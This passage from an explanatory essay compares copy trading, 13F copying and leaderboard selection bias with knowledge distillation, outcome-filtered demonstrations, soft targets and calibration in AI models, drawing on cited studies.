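A leader can also gain at the copiers' expense without selling anything to them. According to Guan, leaders on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit receive 10% to 15% of their copiers' profits and typically bear none of the copiers' losses. Suppose copiers have \$100,000 behind a leader who receives 10% of their profits, and the leader takes a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 20%. The leader receives \$2,000 if the bet wins and owes nothing if it loses, so on average the leader gains \$1,000 and the copiers lose \$1,000. A riskier bet would increase both amounts.

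Other payment schemes create different incentives. ZuluTrade pays leaders according to how much their followers trade, which rewards frequent trading whether or not it makes money. Outside the US, eToro pays leaders up to 1.5% of the money invested in copying them, which rewards them for attracting more money.

The record that attracts copiers can be misleading. Guan, drawing on a 2024 study of cryptocurrency platforms by Kawai and colleagues, describes a leader who opens two portfolios, using one to bet \$1,000 that a price will rise and the other to bet \$1,000 that it will fall. The two bets almost cancel out, but one portfolio will show a large profit and may reach the platform's leaderboard. The leader closes the losing portfolio and earns commission from the people who copy the winner. If the winner soon starts losing, the leader can begin again. ZuluTrade allows each leader up to ten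 accounts.

In Russ's theoretical model, from *Social trading, correlated retail investing and non-fundamental speculation*, social trading causes additional losses for retail investors but does not harm price efficiency or financial stability. If the model is right, a regulator who watches only for disorderly prices could miss the harm to copiers.

### Public filings and prices

Most fund managers gain nothing from having copiers. Other funds can use a manager's quarterly filing to copy the manager or to front-run (buy ahead of purchases they expect the manager to make). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Strategic Use of Form 13F Restatements by Hedge Funds* (2021), managers often ask the SEC for permission to disclose some holdings late for this reason. The filing may therefore omit the positions a copier would most like to see.

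If many people act on a filing at once, its publication alone could move prices. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence on pump.fun. NYU Stern's *Prof. Stephen Brown's research on hedge fund filings is highlighted* summarises a 2013 study in which Brown and Schwarz found that trading spiked around filing dates. Over the long term, the disclosed stocks returned no more on average than similar stocks.

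The spike in trading suggests that investors react to the filings, but it does not by itself show that prices moved. A rush of buyers would normally push a price up, but every trade has both a buyer and a seller. The long-term result is also ambiguous. Copiers may have competed the profit away, or the holdings may have had no special value left by the time the managers filed.

### What carries over to AI

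Price impact has no equivalent when a student model learns a correct answer, but the leader's reaction to being copied does. A trader may have built their record before anyone copied them, but copiers' results depend on what the trader does afterward. In the earlier notation, the presence of copiers becomes part of $x_t$, what the agent knows when it acts, so the same policy can produce different actions and the old record becomes a poor guide to them.

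A company that sells access to a language model is in a comparable position when it learns that a rival is training on the model's answers. It can shorten, alter or withhold parts of them to make the model harder to distil. Unlike a manipulative trader, the company doesn't want to be copied, but the copier faces a similar problem because the new outputs may lack what made the old ones worth copying.

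None of these market studies tested a student model, and a student has one advantage over traders who copy a leader. It keeps what it learned from a teacher's earlier answers even if later ones become less useful, whereas copiers lose money on the next trade they repeat once the leader starts exploiting them.

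## Choosing whom and which successes to copy

Copiers can lose money even when the leader is honest and the price hasn't moved, because they usually choose leaders by past results. A good result can come from skill, luck or heavy risk-taking, and a ranking by past results mixes all three.

If 1,000 traders with no skill each make ten bets at even odds, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. On average, about one of them will do so and top the ranking. That trader can expect to win five of the next ten bets, like everyone else. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When luck contributes to an extreme result, the next result tends to be closer to the average.

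Even if 50 of the 1,000 traders are skilled enough to win 60% of their bets, on average only 0.30 of them will win all ten, compared with 0.93 of the other 950. About three in four traders with a perfect record are therefore still unskilled. A perfect record raises the probability of skill from 5% to about 25%, but a copier should expect a trader with one to win only about 52% of future bets. A longer record would better distinguish skilled traders from unskilled ones.

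Ranking traders by return also favours those who take large risks. Suppose 1,000 unskilled traders each make ten even-money bets with a 50% chance of winning. Half are cautious and stake 1% of their starting money on each bet, while the other half are bold and stake 10%. A cautious trader can gain at most 10%, but a bold trader with six wins and four losses gains 20%. About 38% of the bold traders, or 190 people, do at least that well and rank above every cautious trader. About as many bold traders lose 20% or more, but a copier who reads only the top of the ranking never sees them.

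### How long profits last on Polymarket

Jia and Sun, who ran the small copying test on Polymarket, also studied whether profitable wallets stay profitable. Of the 1.54 million wallets they could evaluate for 2026, 69% lost money, and the top 1% earned 89% of all the winners' profits.

Among 1,101 wallets with good recent records, the odds of a profitable week were 2.63 times as high after a profitable week as after a week without a profit. For example, a wallet with a 40% chance of a profit after a week without one would have a 64% chance after a profitable week.

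To test how useful this was for prediction, Jia and Sun built a model from the previous week's result, the number of trades and the size of the profit or loss. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wallet that went on to make a profit than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.681 on all the data, but only 0.577 once they dropped the weeks with zero profit.

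A wallet with exactly zero profit was probably idle. Idle wallets tend to stay idle and cannot make a profit, so much of the model's apparent skill may have come from identifying them. When the zero-profit weeks were excluded, knowing whether the previous week was profitable reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by less than 1%.

Even the remaining persistence need not come from skill. Someone who buys Polymarket shares at 95 cents, when the true chance of winning is 95%, makes a profit 19 times out of 20 but breaks even on average. Their wallet can show many profitable weeks in a row without any skill. This way of trading is common. Jia and Sun identified a group of 252 wallets that typically made nearly half their purchases at 90 cents or more.

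Related bets can also make a record look more impressive than it is. A trader who wins twenty bets that all depend on the same election has been right about only one election. In simulations, Jia and Sun measured the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of traders labelled skilled who are not. It was 12.5% to 39.4% when the test did not account for the links between bets, and 0.4% to 0.6% when it did.

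Their own simulated copying account shows how much can depend on one bet. It made a profit of about \$44, but would have lost \$12 without the \$56 it made from a single bet on the price of a cryptocurrency.

### Why a high win rate can mislead

Liu, Nacher and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading*, analysed 28.5 million currency and commodity trades made on a trading platform between 2010 and 2012. About two-thirds were mirror trades, which automatically copy a leader's trades. About 83% of these made money, but the average winning trade returned about 0.18%, while the average losing one lost about 0.9%, so it took about five wins to make up for one loss. Overall, mirror trades returned about 0.03%.

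Leaders can produce this pattern by taking small profits quickly and holding losing trades in the hope that prices recover. Their win rate stays high until one loss becomes very large. Liu and colleagues found that losing traders outnumbered winning ones at almost every win rate below 95%, which makes the win rate nearly useless for choosing a leader.

### Leaderboards and popularity

Copiers seem to rely heavily on the ranking a platform shows them first. *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska et al., 2024) studied the cryptocurrency platforms TraderWagon and Bybit between October 2022 and August 2023. TraderWagon ranked portfolios by their recent percentage return, and Bybit by the total profit their copiers had made over seven days. On each platform, popularity followed the default ranking more closely than it followed the other measures tested.

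TraderWagon limits how many people can copy each portfolio, so Kawai and colleagues measured popularity by the share of places taken. Before the site's redesign, being on the first page of the leaderboard was associated with an increase in popularity of 22 percentage points at the median and 77 points near the top of the popularity range. With leaderboard position held constant, an extra 100 percentage points of return was associated with an increase of only about 3 points. The Bybit results are harder to interpret because a ranking by copiers' total profit automatically favours portfolios that already have many copiers.

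Bybit's highest level, Gold, went to leaders with consistent profits. Their portfolios ranked near the top when they were promoted, but most had fallen far down the rankings about a week later. Copiers made money at first, then their profits fell sharply. The worst quarter of these portfolios had lost their copiers more than \$15,000 each within ten days. Regression to the mean would explain a return to average results, but not losses this large, so the leaders were probably also taking big risks.

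Some leaders close their losing portfolios and keep the winners. Kawai and colleagues traced one leader on TraderWagon who opened dozens of portfolios, although the platform allowed only six at a time. One reached the front page in February 2023, and most of the later ones closed at a loss within days. A copier who looked only at the successful portfolio would have mistaken the best of many attempts for a typical one.

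On the trading platform eToro, users could see how many people copied a trader and how well that trader had recently done. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) examined 164,634 eToro traders between April and October 2013. It found that popularity drove users' choice of whom to copy much more than returns over the previous 30 days did. The correlation between a trader's popularity and recent return averaged only 0.11, and past returns did not predict later ones.

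Among people who both copied trades and made their own, copied trades also lost money, an average of 0.61%, compared with 0.07% for their own trades. Because the same people made both kinds of trade, the gap cannot be explained simply by weaker traders choosing to copy. Liu and colleagues, however, found a small profit for mirror trades. The two studies cover different periods, and Joseph and colleagues averaged over traders, whereas Liu and colleagues seem to have averaged over trades, which gives very active accounts more weight.

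People who switched leaders more often did better. Joseph and colleagues attribute this to faster adaptation, but if past returns don't predict later ones, it's unclear how a copier would know whom to switch to. In the researchers' simulation, copiers did better when they gave more weight to performance, but the simulated traders had short runs of good and bad results that copiers could exploit.

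#### When popularity is useful information

Following the crowd can be sensible if earlier copiers chose for good reasons. In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) studied 57,455 eToro users and found that popular traders attracted the most new copiers, but mainly when those traders were performing well.

Their model has two steps. A user first considers a trader with a probability proportional to the trader's popularity, then decides whether to copy based on recent performance. The probability of choosing trader $j$ is

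$$P(j)=\frac{p_j q_j}{\sum_k p_k q_k}$$

where $p_j$ is the number of copiers and $q_j$ is $\eta$ after a good result and $1-\eta$ after a bad one, with $\eta$ above one half. Suppose one trader has 90 copiers and another has 10, and $\eta$ is 0.6. If the popular trader has a bad day and the other a good one, the popular trader still attracts $36/(36+6)$, or 86%, of new copiers. A long run of such days would gradually reverse their positions.

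Krafft and colleagues proved that when a large group follows this rule, each trader's popularity comes to approximate the probability that the trader is the best, given all the results so far. Each user can then benefit from evidence that others have gathered. But the proof assumes that one trader is better than the rest and has good days more often. If returns don't persist, as Joseph and colleagues found for 2013, popularity mostly reflects past luck.

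#### Leaders' comments

Leaders can also attract copiers by writing about their portfolios. Ammann and Schaub (2020), in *Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings?*, studied 2,161 portfolios on a European platform in 2013 and 2014. Followers put more money into portfolios with good recent returns. After a leader posted a comment, net investment in the portfolio was also 6% higher the next day, and it remained higher for about three weeks.

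The comments did not predict better performance once Ammann and Schaub accounted for general market movements and investment style. Over the two years, followers' investments made the day after a comment returned 1.3%, compared with 6.5% for those made on other days and 25.1% for a European share index. Followers also trailed after the adjustment for risk and style, but in most of these tests the shortfall could have been due to chance.

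In a separate experiment with 800 people, Ammann and Schaub randomly attached an optimistic or pessimistic comment to one of two similar portfolios. People chose the portfolio more often when its comment was optimistic. This supports the view that comments influence copiers and don't just appear when a portfolio is already attractive.

### A laboratory test of copying and risk

In *Copy Trading* (2018), Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer tested what happens when people can see and copy successful investors. They had 176 participants at the University of Heidelberg choose one of four assets, from a safe one with a fixed payment to a very risky one that could crash to half its starting price. Chance alone determined price movements. Participants knew how each asset worked and could simulate possible results before choosing.

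Everyone made the choice twice. Before the second round, one group saw 80 earlier participants ranked by their first-round profits. Another group saw the same ranking with a button to copy one of those participants' second-round decisions. The comparison group saw no ranking.

| Group | People | Chose the riskiest asset in round two |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranking | 48 | 47.9% |
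| Ranking and copy button | 48 | 64.6%, counting those who copied someone who had chosen it |

Of the 17 people who copied, 12 chose the top earner, and 15 chose someone who had held the riskiest asset. In the group with the button, 29% looked only at the top five names, so they never saw how badly that asset could turn out. An earlier choice between lotteries had suggested that only one of the 48 liked risk enough to want that asset.

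The ranking clearly increased risk-taking. The evidence that the button increased it further is weaker, because the last two groups differed by only eight people. The journal version, *Copy trading* (2020), also concludes that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking.

The group with the copy button still earned the most on average. The top-ranked participant unexpectedly switched to a safer asset in the second round and did well, as did the 12 people who had copied that participant. They had chosen whom to copy based on a lucky result with a risky asset, and their own gains from the safer asset were also luck.

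Rankings can reduce some kinds of activity. In an experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission, described in *Gamification Revisited*, people who saw a leaderboard made 14% fewer trades than the control group. Those with a copy trading feature directed 18% more of their trading volume to promoted stocks.

### Keeping only demonstrations that ended well

A developer choosing demonstrations faces much the same problem as someone using a leaderboard to choose whom to copy. Removing failed demonstrations may keep a student model from learning some bad actions, but the successful ones may also teach bad actions if luck decided how they ended.

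A developer has 100 demonstrations of a choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always pays 1. The gamble pays 3 one time in five and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.6. In the demonstrations, fifty safe actions paid 1, ten gambles paid 3 and forty gambles paid nothing. A student that learns by behaviour cloning will choose each action as often as it appears in the training data.

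| Demonstrations kept | Share that are gambles | Student's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50% | 0.80 |
| The 60 that paid something | 17% | 0.93 |
| The 10 that paid most | 100% | 0.60 |

Removing the complete failures helps, but keeping only the best results makes the student perform worse than it would with no filtering. More data would not fix this, because even among a million demonstrations, every payment of 3 would come from a gamble.

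The same problem affects outcome-conditioned learning, which keeps all the demonstrations but labels each with its result. The model learns $p(a \mid s, R)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ given that the final result was $R$. After training, the developer asks for a high $R$ and the model produces the actions that usually preceded it. In the example, asking for $R = 3$ makes the model gamble every time.

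Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved when this method works. With unlimited data and a model that learns it perfectly, the method reliably achieves a requested result only if selecting demonstrations by that result leaves the behaviour of the environment unchanged. In symbols, for every step $t$,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, R)$$

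The left side is the probability of a situation after certain actions in all the data, and the right side is the same probability among demonstrations with result $R$. The gamble doesn't pass this test because it succeeds one time in five overall but every time among the demonstrations with result 3, so a student trained on those never sees it fail.

Paster and colleagues solve this by replacing each demonstration's result with the average result of similar behaviour. Their method, ESPER, trains a neural network to group demonstrations by what the agent did, regardless of how lucky it was. In the example, it would label every gamble 0.6 and every safe action 1, so asking for the highest result would produce the safe action.

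They compared ESPER with ordinary outcome-conditioned learning on three tasks that involve chance, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1:

| Task | Conditioning on the actual result | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| A simple gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The problem mostly didn't show up in earlier tests because they used simulated robots and Atari games in which the same actions nearly always have the same result. In such environments, repeating a successful sequence of actions works.

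In both markets and machine learning, selecting on a result that luck helped produce overstates the value of the actions behind it. A copier should therefore judge a leader by all of their portfolios, much as ESPER averages over failed gambles as well as successful ones. A developer can often keep the failures for this purpose, but a leader may have already closed the failed portfolios.

### Filtering a language model's solutions by the final answer

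Developers can have a language model write several solutions to a math problem, keep those with the correct final answer and train a student model on them. Arithmetic doesn't change from one attempt to the next, so a sound solution will work again. But the filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Let $s$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning and $g$ the probability that an unsound one passes the check. If all sound solutions pass, the share of kept solutions that are sound is

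$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)g}$$

Suppose the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. On multiple-choice questions with four options, an unsound attempt that guesses passes a quarter of the time, so only half of the kept solutions are sound. If the answer is a number that an unsound attempt reaches one time in a thousand, more than 99% of the kept solutions are sound.

The same check works less well on harder problems. If 5% of unsound solutions pass, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, 83% of the kept solutions are sound. If it reasons soundly in only 1% of attempts, that share falls to 17%. Repeated attempts make this worse for problems the model can't solve at all. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing by accident, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. Like the trader's ten straight wins, such a pass is likely only because there were so many attempts.

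Keeping only successful attempts is sound when the same actions reliably lead to the same result and bad work rarely passes the check. A computer-checked proof meets both conditions well if the formal statement matches the intended problem. A program that passes its tests will usually pass them again, but it may still fail on other inputs if the tests cover only a few. For a trade or a bet, one good result is weak evidence that the decision was good, so the developer needs the average over many similar decisions, including those that lost.

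Keeping only a teacher model's correct solutions changes the mix of problems in the training data, even if the check for correctness is perfect. If the teacher solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 5 of 100 hard ones, about 95% of the kept solutions will be for easy problems. The student then gets the least practice on the problems where the teacher was weakest. Sampling more solutions to the hard problems can restore the balance, but it also gives faulty solutions more chances to pass an imperfect check.

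## The size of each bet and the confidence behind each answer

A copier can take the same side of every bet as the leader, at the same price, and still earn less. If the leader stakes more on the better bets, some of the leader's profit comes from the sizes of the stakes, and a copier who stakes the same amount each time misses that part.

### Profit from choosing bets and profit from sizing them

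Let $s$ be the amount staked on a bet and $e$ its edge, the expected profit per unit staked. The expected profit on the bet is $se$, and its average over many bets is

$$\overline{se} = \bar{s}\,\bar{e} + \operatorname{cov}(s,e)$$

A bar means an average, and the covariance $\operatorname{cov}(s,e)$ is the average of $(s-\bar{s})(e-\bar{e})$. The formula follows from writing each stake and each edge as its average plus a deviation, then multiplying the two. The terms with only one deviation average to zero. That leaves $\bar{s}\bar{e}$, which is what the bettor would earn with equal stakes, and the covariance, which is positive if larger stakes tend to go with larger edges.

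Suppose a leader makes two kinds of bet equally often:

| | Stake | Edge | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bets | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Weak bets | 1 | −2% | −0.02 |
| Average | 3 | 4% | 0.24 |

A copier who stakes 3 on every bet expects to earn 3 × 4% = 0.12 per bet. The leader expects 0.24, with the extra 0.12 coming from the covariance between stake and return. Per unit staked, the leader earns 8% and the copier 4%. The leader needs only to be less sure of the weak bets, even without knowing that they lose money.

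Staking the same amount on every bet can also help the copier. If the leader staked 1 on the strong bets and 5 on the weak ones, the leader would break even and the copier would still earn 4%.

Some records include the size of each bet. Someone who copies a 13F filing can keep the proportions between the holdings, but can't tell how large the holdings are relative to the manager's own money, because the filing doesn't show how much the manager has borrowed.

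### The Kelly rule

Size also matters when every bet is equally good, because a bettor who stakes too much can go broke on winning bets. Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth on each bet at even odds and wins with probability $p$. Over a long series, wealth grows per bet at a rate of

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The growth rate is highest at $f = 2p-1$, which is called the Kelly rule after John Kelly of Bell Labs. With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of wealth. The last column below shows what \$100 becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses, in any order.

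| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet | \$100 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | \$450 |
| 20% | 2.0% | \$749 |
| 40% | −0.2% | \$78 |

All three bettors made the same bets and won the same ones. If a bettor stakes 40% of their money each time, a win followed by a loss turns \$100 into \$140 and then \$84, and a 60% win rate doesn't quite make up for this. The average amount of money over all possible outcomes still rises by 8% a bet, but a few very lucky runs account for most of it.

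In a prediction market, the best stake depends on the price as well. For a share that costs $c$ dollars and pays one dollar with probability $p$, the Kelly stake is

$$f = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

A leader who follows this rule and buys at 50 cents stakes 20% of wealth when 60% sure and 4% when 52% sure. A record that omits bet sizes shows the same purchase in both cases. If the two kinds of bet are equally common and the leader's beliefs are accurate, the leader's wealth grows by about 1.05% a bet. A copier who stakes 12% every time grows by only 0.72% a bet, because the copier's wealth tends to shrink over repeated weaker bets.

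Copying the leader's stake exactly can also be a mistake, because the right size depends on the copier's own edge, which may be smaller than the leader's. If the copier has to pay 55 cents for the share that the leader bought at 50, the best stake falls from 20% to 11% of the bankroll, and at 60 cents it is zero.

### The part leverage played in Berkshire's returns

Borrowing made Warren Buffett's bets larger than Berkshire Hathaway's own money would have allowed. *Buffett’s Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) estimated from Berkshire's balance sheets that the company held an average of \$1.70 of assets for every dollar of its own money. A narrower measure, which counts only debt and insurance money as borrowing, gave \$1.40.

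"Buffett's Alpha" also calculates what the US stocks in Berkshire's 13F filings would have earned without leverage. The table compares average yearly returns above those of Treasury bills. Volatility is how much the returns varied, and the Sharpe ratio is that average return divided by the volatility.

| | Period | Return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire | 1976–2017 | 18.6% | 23.5% | 0.79 |
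| Its disclosed stocks | 1980–2017 | 12.0% | 16.2% | 0.74 |
| US stock market | 1976–2017 | 7.5% | 15.3% | 0.49 |

The stocks disclosed in Berkshire's filings earned nearly as much per unit of risk as Berkshire itself, but only about two-thirds of its return. Someone who copied the filings would therefore have reproduced most of the skill but much less of the profit. The table somewhat overstates the difference because only Berkshire's figure includes the late 1970s, when the company did exceptionally well.

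Leverage explains much less of why Berkshire beat the market. The market with the same 1.7-to-1 leverage would have returned 12.7%, far below Berkshire's 18.6%.

In principle, the copier could borrow too. If the copier had borrowed 45 cents at the Treasury bill rate for each dollar of their own, the disclosed stocks would have matched Berkshire's volatility and returned about 17.4%. Few investors can borrow that cheaply, but Berkshire often paid less. Its insurance companies collect premiums long before they pay claims and can invest the money in the meantime. Frazzini and colleagues put the average cost of this money at 1.72% a year, about 3 percentage points below the Treasury bill rate.

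The filings leave out the private companies that made this possible. These companies made up an average of 65% of Berkshire's portfolio from 1980, and *Demystifying Buffett's Investment Success (Summary)* (Patel, 2018) says their role was largely to provide tax benefits and cheaper leverage.

A copier who borrowed money would also have had to survive the bad years. Between June 1998 and February 2000, Berkshire's shares lost 44% while the market gained 32%, and a lender might have forced an ordinary investor to sell. Copying a fund without its leverage can even be lucky, as it was for the investors who copied Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund.

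### Stakes in the Polymarket test

Jia and Sun used the size of a leader's purchase to help decide whether to copy it, but not to decide how much to stake. A purchase more than twice the leader's usual size was one of several signals that could trigger a copy. For example, one wallet spent \$443 on shares in J.D. Vance winning the 2028 Republican nomination, about 3.5 times its median purchase on political markets. The copying rule would stake \$1 on a purchase like this, the same as on any other it copied.

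Even a copier who wanted to match the leader's stake would have had trouble measuring it, because the leader's first order may be a small part of the eventual bet. Additions to existing positions made up 55% of the wallet activity that Jia and Sun recorded, while first purchases made up only 11.5%.

The simulated account had used larger stakes early in the test, and its results depended heavily on them:

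| Simulated purchases | Number | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stakes | 44 | +\$75.73 |
| Smaller stakes | 239 | −\$31.55 |
| All | 283 | +\$44.18 |

The account would have lost money without its \$56 win on a cryptocurrency's price. That win must have come from one of the larger stakes, because the software never paid less than 5 cents a share, so a \$1 stake could win at most \$19.

The account spent \$693 in total. If each smaller purchase cost the standard \$1, the larger ones cost about \$10 each. The account then made about 6% on the money it staked, but with equal stakes it would have lost nearly 9%. In the formula, the average edge was negative, but the covariance was large enough to outweigh it.

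This covariance doesn't measure the leaders' skill at sizing bets, because the copier set the stakes. They were larger at the start of the test and smaller later, so a stake's size depended on its date, not on anyone's confidence. The result does show how much a few large stakes can matter. When the simulated and live accounts completed the same 18 trades, they lost almost the same amount, \$3.23 and \$3.19.

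### Soft targets and temperature

A hard target is a single answer used for training. Like a record of a bet that leaves out the stake, it omits how sure the teacher was. Soft targets include this information because they give the teacher's full probabilities.

Soft targets help less when the teacher is almost certain, because the other probabilities are too small to affect training much. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 2 that a model takes for a 3 with probability one in a million and for a 7 with probability one in a billion. For another 2, these probabilities could be reversed. Their ratio shows which digit each 2 resembles more, but ignoring it barely increases the student's loss.

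Their solution was to raise the temperature, a number $T$ that flattens the probabilities. A neural network first computes a score $z_i$ for each possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The usual temperature is 1. A higher one has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. For the handwritten 2, ignoring the other seven digits:

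| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 53.9% | 27.0% | 19.1% |

The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then runs at a temperature of 1 afterwards. Raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but it helps the student learn how the teacher's probabilities for a 3 and a 7 differ.

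On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 for images of other digits. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

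"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also applies the method to speech recognition. The models learned from about 2,000 hours of recorded English to match short slices of sound to one of 14,000 categories. A single model got 58.9% of the slices right, and the averaged predictions of ten models got 61.1%. A single student trained with the ten models' soft targets got 60.8%, keeping more than 80% of the improvement.

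The benefit of soft targets is clearer when models are trained on only 3% of the speech data. A model trained on hard targets got 44.5% of the slices right, while one trained on soft targets got 57.0%, close to the result with all the data. The soft targets came from a model trained on the full data, so they carried some information from speech that wasn't in the student's training data. The hard targets were the labels in the data, not the teacher's top answers, so the experiment doesn't measure exactly what a student loses by seeing only the teacher's answers.

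Matching more of the teacher's probabilities is not always better, though. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared teacher and student language models across their whole vocabularies in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. Much of the difference came from common tokens such as "the" and "a" in places where neither model was likely to use them. If a student is trained to match every probability, much of its training may therefore go toward reducing differences that don't matter.

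### Copying a chess engine's moves or its evaluations

Suppose the best move in one chess position gives a 55% chance of winning and the second-best gives 54%. In another position, the figures are 55% and 5%. A student that learns only the best moves gets the same kind of example from both, although a mistake in the second would probably lose the game.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much this information helps. They used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through many possible continuations, to evaluate positions from 10 million online games. They then trained separate networks to predict Stockfish's best move (behaviour cloning), the chance of winning from a position, and the chance of winning after each legal move. None of the networks searched ahead when it played.

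The clone was the weakest. In one comparison of small networks, it solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, while the network that evaluated every move solved 83.3%. But a game supplies about 30 times as many move evaluations as best moves, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million training examples for each network. The table shows how far each network led the clone in Elo points, the standard measure of chess strength:

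| What the network predicts | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

With matched data, evaluating moves was no longer better than evaluating positions, but both methods still rated about 250 points above the clone. A player with a 250-point lead can expect to score about 81%, counting a draw as half a win.

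Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the clone fell behind because its training data contained less information, and that training it on probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The training data may not explain all of the 250-point gap, because the value networks also had an advantage during play. They evaluated every legal move separately before choosing, while the clone chose a move in one step.

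Later work is consistent with their suspicion. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the strongest chess network that plays without search learned to predict how often a searching engine had explored each move, which is a kind of soft target. That network also had a different design and different data, so we can't tell how much of its strength came from the soft targets.

Evaluations can lose important differences too. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. Their network could then switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it sometimes drew or lost games it had been winning. They had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

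Even with an evaluation of every move to learn from, the largest network did not play as well as the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations. In a tournament, the network reached 2299 Elo and Stockfish reached 2711. At that difference, the network would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. The same network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess, but ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable.

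Imitators fall short in chess and betting for different reasons. A student that reproduced every one of Stockfish's moves would play exactly as well as Stockfish, even without knowing how good each move was. Lacking those evaluations hurts a student only because it has to work out what to do in new positions. In betting, a copier who takes the same side as the leader on every bet can still earn less by staking different amounts.

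### Confidence in distilled language models

Another reason a distilled model may need accurate confidence levels is that people may rely on them. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Soft targets record the teacher's confidence whether or not it is justified, so they can pass on bad calibration along with useful information. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher was on average 74.5% confident on a set of algebra problems but got only 44.7% right. The student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate.

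A student can also become too confident by imitating a teacher that is right to be sure. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which the same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher sees help such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer and states its confidence, and it learns to match the probabilities the teacher would have given at each step. After this training, Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of science questions correctly, up from 31.0%, and its average stated confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%.

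In this case the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 to 48 points because accuracy rose more than confidence, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method makes overconfidence worse. On questions about using software tools, the probability that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, because the model now stated almost the same confidence for every answer. That result supports their conclusion more, but across the two models and two subjects they tested, this probability fell in two cases and rose in the other two.

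A student that is less accurate than its teacher should be less confident, just as a copier who pays more than the leader should stake less. Zhang and colleagues had the student attempt each question several times and trained it to state its own success rate, which made it much better calibrated. Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the tool questions was then 69.9%, and its accuracy was 70.6%.

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) found that when students were trained on a single answer per question, each student's answers varied less than the teacher's, but separately trained students still differed considerably from one another. One student's consistency is therefore weak evidence that the teacher was sure. Averaging several of the teacher's answers reduced the noise.

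Distillation does not always make a model more confident. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during a language model's initial training and found that most students that got better at predicting text also became less confident. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports students that estimated their own uncertainty about as well as their teachers did. Those students learned specifically to reproduce uncertainty, and only on tasks with a fixed list of labels, where a model can give a probability for every possible answer.

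## Context the agent had and the copier lacks

A copier may know what a leader bought, when, and how much, and still misunderstand the purchase. The public record may show only part of the leader's position, or the leader may have acted on information that a list of trades would not include.

### Holdings missing from the public filing

The SEC can let a manager keep a stock out of a 13F filing, usually for up to a year. When that permission expires, or if the SEC denies the request, the manager must list the stock in a public amendment to the original filing. The amendment usually comes too late for copiers, but it lets researchers see what the original filing left out.

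Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, collected original filings and amendments from 1999 to 2007 and found that only 232 of 3,134 institutions had kept holdings confidential. Hedge funds made up about 30% of the institutions but 56% of the confidential filings. Those that kept holdings confidential hid about a third of their portfolios by value.

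The researchers compared the hidden stocks with those that the same hedge funds had disclosed, over the same dates. Stocks hidden for a year had abnormal returns 5.2 percentage points a year higher by one method of adjusting for risk and style, and 7.5 points higher by another. For stocks hidden for only two months, the differences were 6.5 and 5.3 points at an annual rate.

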